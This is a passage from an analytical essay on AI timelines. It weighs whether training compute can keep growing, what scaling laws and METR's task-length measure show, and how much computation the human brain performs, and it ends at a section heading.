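The length of training runs may stop growing first. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, a shorter run that starts later produces a better model by the same finishing date. Epoch AI estimates this length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, give or take two years. Run length has recently grown about 1.4-fold a year. Without that growth, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers compensated by adding chips faster.

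Electricity is a harder limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to company figures cited by Epoch AI. Capacity roughly tripled each year, while computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Five more years of tripling would bring OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027, perhaps 12 gigawatts, already implies somewhat slower growth.

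In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000 times before they reach limits on power and other inputs. At the current pace of fivefold a year, that would take less than six years. Spread over ten years, the same growth would average only about 2.5-fold a year, so they don't assume that the current pace lasts for a decade.

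How much room for growth remains depends on which model one measures from. A 2024 Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but only 400 times Grok 4's. If that is the ceiling, developers who kept up the recent pace of growth would reach it in 2029.

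Enough hardware already exists for the next step or two of growth in training compute. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 percent of top speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days, or complete one ten times as large in a hundred days. If nobody has done a run that large, the reason isn't a shortage of chips in one place.

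Beyond that, the pace of construction starts to matter. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the computing capacity of the largest data centre will have grown slightly more than twofold a year from late 2026. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have to use a larger share of each site, link sites or train longer.

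Total chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have so far outgrown the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the total.

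Data is another constraint. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a 10,000-fold increase split evenly between them needs about a hundred times as much of each. People won't write a hundred times as much text in the next few years. Developers would have to use other material, such as video or AI-written text, or make the model larger without enough data to match, which improves it less for the same compute.

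### Will investors keep paying?

Suppose a leading training run costs $500 million today. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $900 billion in six years. Money and electricity would therefore become hard to obtain at about the same time.

In 2026 investors were still willing to pay for more compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

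Much of this money comes from outside sources. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year, at which point they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which uses Anthropic as a test case, Epoch AI still considers financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

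Rising revenue is one reason for confidence that training compute will keep growing. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Customers are also competing for scarce hardware, and by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent.

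Goldman Sachs expects AI capital spending in the United States to rise from 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. Spending on earlier technologies of similar breadth peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP, so this level has precedents. But the forecast also implies a sharp slowdown in growth. The share rises by only 12 percent in 2028, and even if chips also improve by 49 percent, the computing power bought in a year would grow by only about two-thirds, before counting GDP growth.

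You goes further, arguing that once the top developers use most of the world's AI compute, fourfold annual growth in training compute would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. He thinks spending could be around $1 trillion in 2027, and that it could keep growing this fast from there only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

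Training compute can keep growing at its recent pace past the late 2020s only if AI is already transforming the economy, but the trend was supposed to help show that transformative AI is near. AI that falls well short of transformative could still earn enough to pay for the next few increases in compute, so the argument isn't hopelessly circular. But someone who expects fast growth through the 2030s has to argue separately that those earnings will arrive. Without that argument, we should expect growth to slow but not stop, because even with constant spending, the stock of chips would grow for years and the chips themselves would keep improving.

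### Laws and trends

Karl Popper discussed this kind of inference in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a critique of theories that claim to predict the course of history. He argued that a law describes what happens at any time or place where certain conditions hold, while a trend describes what happened in a particular place over a particular period. Population may grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade, without any law of nature having changed. Popper complained that some theorists treated trends as laws and couldn't imagine the conditions behind them changing.

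He didn't conclude that trends are useless for prediction. If forecasters can identify the conditions that keep a trend going, they can ask whether those conditions will last. The trend in training compute can continue only if larger runs keep producing better models, customers pay for the improvement, investors expect them to go on paying, builders can get chips and electricity, and governments allow it. The fivefold growth since 2020 is evidence that these conditions held between 2020 and 2025, but expecting them to hold in 2035 requires a separate reason.

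With GPT-5, a condition for continued growth in training compute failed without any physical obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it could get better results by refining a model after the initial stage of training. Applying this refinement in a run larger than GPT-4.5's would have taken more time, and competition probably put the company in a hurry. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

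Other companies made similar choices, putting a great deal of compute into experiments with training methods, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If developers conclude that larger runs are poor value, they will stop paying for them even when they can afford to continue.

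OpenAI's choice to buy less compute for GPT-5 than it could have doesn't contradict the affordability premise, which is only that developers *could* buy a certain amount for one run. But nobody builds data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars for runs that nobody wants, so if developers lost interest in such runs for long enough, the capacity wouldn't exist.

Popper also argued more generally that history can't be predicted, because it depends on what people will discover, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. His argument is a bigger problem for forecasts of algorithmic progress than for forecasts of compute. Ordering more chips and building more power plants requires no discoveries, at least for the next few years.

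### Which regularity should continue?

Even if the conditions hold, a forecaster still has to choose what to extrapolate. Nelson Goodman showed how difficult this is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to cover things that are green and first examined before some future date, and things that are blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two imply different colors for any emerald first examined after that date.

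Two realistic hypotheses about training compute are that it grows fivefold every year, and that it does so until about 2030 and then grows only as fast as the economy and chip design allow. Every data point up to 2026 fits both, so we can't decide between them by taking more measurements of past growth.

Goodman answered that we should prefer hypotheses whose terms are "entrenched", meaning that people have often used them in successful predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use, unlike "grue". Exponential growth is well entrenched in computing, because engineers have projected it successfully since the 1960s. But the S-curve, in which growth starts fast and then levels off, is also well entrenched in the history of technology, so entrenchment doesn't clearly favor either one.

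If a $500 million training run became 3.5 times as expensive every year for ten years, it would cost about $140 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. The trend in training costs therefore conflicts with another regularity, that societies have put at most about 5 percent of GDP into building any one technology of this kind. There is more reason to trust the second regularity, because it covers several technologies over a much longer period and because people obviously need most of what they produce for other things. So we should expect the trend in costs to end, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

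The estimated growth rate also depends on which models and years are counted. In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, it ranged from 3.3- to 9.5-fold a year. Over a decade, projections from those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Epoch AI has good reasons for choosing four- to fivefold, for example that language models had been catching up, but those reasons come from knowledge of the industry rather than from the curve.

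### Two track records

What We Owe The Future takes its solar-power example from work by Rupert Way and colleagues, in which extending the past trend in costs gave much better forecasts than the energy models did. The example shows that experts who are confident a trend must soon slow down can be badly wrong.

The evidence for extending trends goes beyond this one case. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer, one of Way's co-authors, and François Lafond tested the method on historical data for 53 technologies. They took costs up to a given year, extended the trend, and compared the forecast with what happened. The method worked well enough to be useful, but its errors grew the further ahead they looked.

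Solar costs are a good analogy for the price of computation but a much worse one for the size of training runs. When solar panels get cheaper, more people can afford them, and the extra production helps to lower costs again. By contrast, every increase in training budgets makes the next one harder to pay for. By the division above, only about a quarter of the growth in training compute comes from falling prices, and the solar case gives good support only for that part.

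Growth in AI training compute has already slowed once. In the 2018 OpenAI blog post *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold growth a year. They warned against being confident that the trend would end soon. The doubling time then lengthened to about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Over eight years, the faster rate gives about 300-million-fold growth and the slower one about 65,000-fold, so a forecaster who relied on the earlier trend would have overestimated compute by a factor of more than 4,000.

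Part of the error arose because the data series ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the two Go programs that Epoch AI later excluded because they distort the trend. The rest may reflect a real change in conditions. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small relative to the hardware already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large, purpose-built clusters, and growth slowed.

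You's account of OpenAI and Anthropic describes a similar situation today, in which the two companies can grow faster than chip production as long as they use only a modest share of the world's chips. The slowdown after 2017 is therefore a closer precedent than solar power for what may happen around 2030. It also shows that a slowdown can be mild, since training compute still grew fourfold a year afterwards, fast enough to take the field from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 in less than six years.

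### Thorstad's objection

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) also uses population growth to warn against extending a growth curve into the future. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

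Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will far surpass human intelligence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, single bottlenecks to hold up the whole process, and physical limits to stop some kinds of improvement. He also says that exponential growth in computing power has usually produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

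The near-term premise requires only that human engineers raise compute to some fixed amount by a stated date, which doesn't depend on this explosive growth. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he commends Cotra and Carlsmith for arguing without the singularity hypothesis. His paper therefore doesn't rebut their claims about timing. It applies much more directly to Chalmers's later steps, from human-level AI to superintelligence, and to the software feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

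Some of his reasons bear on compute, and how much they matter depends on the forecast's deadline. They add little to a forecast about the early 2030s, because a few more years of growth after fifteen years of it would not be extraordinary, and Epoch AI already tries to measure the relevant bottlenecks.

Dung's argument uses a projection that training compute will grow by ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. Larger budgets could supply about four of these if spending on a single training run rose from $500 million to 1 percent of US GDP and then kept pace with an economy growing by 3 percent a year. Cheaper computation would have to supply the other six.

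Thorstad reports that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 7.5 orders of magnitude. But between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research. The best transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and many experts expect this kind of progress to end within the decade or think it already has.

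Six orders of magnitude in 75 years would be a little over half the historical pace, and designers can still improve chips without shrinking transistors. AI chips have recently gained 49 percent a year in performance per dollar. So the projection is reasonable, but it needs engineering evidence as well as the historical curve. Dung's argument could also hold with fewer than ten orders of magnitude if AGI turned out to need less.

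Thorstad's point about linear gains concerns the sufficiency premise instead. If performance rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows tenfold, more compute won't produce an explosion of intelligence. It could still produce human-level AI if performance on these tests leads to general intelligence and only a few more tenfold increases are needed.

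## Do scaling laws show that more compute will produce general intelligence?

Even if developers can buy far more compute, the sufficiency premise still needs evidence that the compute would produce general intelligence. Dung and others rely on scaling laws for this, and it is easy to run three claims together when citing them:

1. As training compute grows, a language model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount.
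2. As the error falls, particular abilities such as arithmetic and programming improve.
3. With enough compute, the result is general intelligence.

As Dung acknowledges, scaling laws directly support only the claim about error.

### The equation

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next, and a loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss with this equation:

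L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. A and B set the size of these errors, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data.

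In 2020, OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 11 percent. They advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about five times as large and use about twice as much data.

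Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the 2020 mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training. It gives the new rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two.

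The equation's constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce them and found that the original fitting algorithm had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
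|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Such fits are delicate. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an algorithm starts from 4,500 combinations of values for the five constants, adjusts each to improve the fit, and keeps the best.

To see how little the loss falls, take Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. That is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants,

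L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Ten times as much compute, split equally, pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

The loss falls by 2.7 percent, which means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. Unlimited compute would raise it to only 16.2 percent.

### From loss to ability

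A small fall in loss can still make a large practical difference. According to the corrected equation, Chinchilla's loss should be only 1.3 percent lower than Gopher's. But on MMLU, a test with exam questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher. We could not have predicted this gain from the equation alone, because it does not relate loss to exam scores.

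The equation isn't specific to intelligence either. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applies it to networks that approximate the quantum states of molecules. Nobody expects such a network to become generally intelligent, however low its error gets. If falling loss leads to general intelligence in language models, it must be because of what predicting human text requires.

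Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on some arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. If abilities do appear without warning, we can infer little from today's failures about what a larger model will be able to do.

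Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. Scores on a test that gives credit only for perfect answers therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

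This makes emergence less mysterious, but the jumps still matter when only a fully correct answer is useful. One wrong digit in an account number, for example, can send a bank transfer to the wrong account. There is also evidence that some jumps don't depend on the metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the metric gave partial credit. A forecaster would need to know that level in advance to predict an ability from loss.

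### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to get from loss to a compute requirement without knowing when individual abilities appear, and without any comparison to the brain. Their *Direct Approach* (2023) asks how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing nobody could tell from a person's:

1. The gap between a model's loss and the floor, L − E, measures how far its predictions are from the real statistics of human text.
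2. The smaller this gap, the more text a judge needs in order to tell the model's writing from a person's. An ideal judge gains L − E units of evidence per token on average and needs about 2.2 units to be 90 percent sure.
3. If a judge can't tell the difference over the length of a whole task, such as writing a scientific paper, the model can do that task about as well as a person.
4. The scaling law gives the compute at which the gap is small enough.

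For Chinchilla the gap is 0.157, so an ideal judge would need only about 14 tokens to be 90 percent sure. Real judges are less perceptive, and the method allows for this by assuming that they need several times as much text. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the corrected constants give the following results:

| Text the judge needs, compared with an ideal judge | Training compute required |
|---|---|
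| The same | 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 1 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

These figures are upper bounds, because a model might do useful research long before its writing was indistinguishable from a scientist's, and because better training methods would lower the requirement. The lowest is about 70 times Grok 4's training compute, and the highest is more than ten trillion times. Dung's projected growth of ten orders of magnitude, starting from Grok 4, would reach the two lower figures but not the highest.

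The calculation extends the equation far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. In the middle row, the gap between the loss and its floor must shrink to about 0.002. The original and corrected estimates of the floor differ by 0.13, roughly 60 times that gap, so we don't know the floor well enough to say when a model would get that close. A run of that size would also need more than 10¹⁷ tokens, hundreds of times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of public human text.

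The weakest step is inferring that a model can do a scientist's work because it can write like one. A model could write a convincing report of an experiment by making up plausible results, and a judge who had not done the experiment might never notice. This matters less in mathematics or programming, because the text itself contains most of the work and a careful reader can check it.

### Would it be a coincidence if progress stopped?

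Dung's coincidence argument depends on the claim that nobody has found an important ability that doesn't improve with scale. In *Inverse Scaling*, Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, the model had to change the ending of a famous quotation, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. But the tasks were narrow, and on several of them performance improved again in even larger models. These results therefore mostly support Dung's claim.

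However, an ability can keep improving without ever reaching human level. If each tenfold increase in compute closes a third of the remaining gap to some limit, as in the Chinchilla example, performance keeps improving but never passes the limit. This pattern doesn't establish whether the limit is above or below human ability.

The coincidence argument also assumes that progress has a single stopping point. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on work that requires judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six models met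 Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

These results show that models can be far ahead in some areas and behind in others, but they don't show that judgment fails to improve with scale. If progress stopped now, AI would be superhuman at some tasks and inadequate at others, and explaining this would not require a coincidence.

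There is also reason to expect progress to slow near human level. Models learn mostly from human-written text, and a perfect imitator of people would write about as well as they do. Yudkowsky has replied that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone recording an experiment's result only has to look at it, while a perfect predictor would have to work it out. That is true of a perfect predictor, but there is little reason to think real models would learn to do this merely because more training slightly lowered their average loss.

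### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Since 2024, developers have relied more and more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that doesn't depend on imitating people. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the successful methods more likely. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose fairly steadily each time it multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning. Accuracy also rose when the finished model used more compute on each answer.

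Extra inference compute can help a lot when someone can check the answers. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that an open model solved 15.9 percent of a set of real software problems with one attempt each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The extra attempts are useful only if the user can pick out a correct solution. Automatic tests can often do that for software, but there is no such test for a promising research direction.

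The Chinchilla equation describes only next-token prediction. A model's ability now also depends on how much compute its developer uses for reinforcement learning and how much the user uses on each task, which is how GPT-5 could outperform its predecessor with less training compute.

This weakens the argument that human text sets a ceiling, at least for tasks with checkable answers, but it does not show that more compute will produce general intelligence. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. METR's results on judgment fit this pattern.

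The rapid early gains may also be temporary. Developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount many times without adding much to their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Loss is hard to interpret, so many forecasters now rely on METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one-half. A two-hour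 horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people about two hours, and the model may finish them much faster.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase per year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Opus 4.6 was so close to the limit of what the tests could measure that the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

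METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

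If this pace continued, by mid-2027 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that this was three to six years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, suggests that AI completing software projects several weeks long on its own should make people reconsider the assumptions behind longer timelines.

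The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

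It is also unclear whether each doubling of task length is equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth reflected how the tasks were spaced on the chart.

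*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows how exponential growth in task length could come from ordinary scaling laws. Suppose a task is a series of steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal error. A model with an error rate of 1 percent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and a model with an error rate of 0.1 percent has an even chance of completing 693. So if the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, the length of task the model has an even chance of completing doubles at the same intervals. The same progress would appear as errors levelling off near zero on a chart of error rates and as exponential growth on a chart of task length.

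METR's data suggest that random slips don't explain all of GPT-5's failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only problem, we would expect mixed results on most tasks of similar length. The consistent failures suggest that the model lacked particular skills, and making fewer slips wouldn't supply them.

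### Does task length track compute?

Both the time horizon and training compute grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but any two exponential trends will look related. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods were nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation in task length, or 95 percent after adjusting for how well each model balanced parameters and data.

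This is evidence that compute itself increases the length of tasks models can complete, though the study covered only two model families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. For most models, this length was estimated from other benchmarks, so the study partly shows that benchmark scores rise with compute.

Whitfill and colleagues then combined this result with a model in which better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. In that model, halving the exponential growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they found that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Their model assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute.

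Since then, the horizon has grown faster than this relationship would predict. It grew about seventeenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, although the largest known training run was still Grok 4's. Larger secret runs could explain part of the difference, and total research compute, which their model uses, certainly grew. But the computing power in OpenAI's data centres was growing only about fourfold a year, while the horizon was growing eight- to tenfold. Reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute probably explain much of the rest.

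Tasks at work are also messier than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR's horizon with records of how AI performs on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR figures from a general index of AI capability, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

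The 33-fold gap alone would delay the forecast by only about three years, since it amounts to about five doublings at the old rate of one every seven months. Naam gives stronger evidence for a late date, finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. That finding covers only four months, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening.

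## How much computation does the human brain perform?

We can't use a scaling law to work out how much compute general intelligence requires, so many forecasters base their estimates on the brain. But brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so we can't count their FLOP/s. We can only estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does, and the answer depends on how closely the computer has to copy the brain.

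The same problem arises with old computer chips. When enthusiasts simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran on a one-gigahertz computer at only a thousandth of the original chip's speed. The computer took about a million clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502. A program written only to play the 6502's games could use far less computation.

The range of estimates is much wider for brains. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behavior of every molecule in a brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. At the other extreme, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. One example is reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a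 review as good as an average peer reviewer's. The machine could work completely differently from a brain.

Carlsmith compares estimating the computation needed to match the brain to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. Similarly, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough without revealing the minimum. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four estimation methods.

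### Counting signals

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its connections to other neurons, and raises or lowers each receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. When a neuron's voltage gets high enough, it fires a spike.

Carlsmith puts most weight on estimating what it would cost to model this process. He assumes that events inside a cell matter to the brain's performance only if they affect the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model can leave out the rest. The main calculation is:

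10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The number of synapses follows from the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith bases this lower rate mainly on the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

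The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers only adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. One researcher, for example, allots 40 FLOP to the way a signal's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates that this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents flowing through a neuron's membrane, though he expects many specialists to find that much detail unnecessary. He guesses that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, fits in the same range. Since he rounds everything to orders of magnitude, adding the three estimates together doesn't change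 the result.

The estimate would rise sharply if the model had to update synapses between spikes too. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Individual neurons may also be more complicated than they are in the simple models. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their network used about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would imply 10²¹ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because a smaller network might be good enough.

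He finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. Brains seem to use many unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity, which a computer could store as one number. Counting parts can also give absurd results for machines we understand. The V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ or so that the chip actually performs.

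This comparison shows how large an error in the brain estimate could be, but not that there is one. If important processing happens inside cells, counting spikes would give too low a figure. The best test would be to build a simplified model of a whole nervous system and see whether it behaves correctly. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

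### Scaling up from vision

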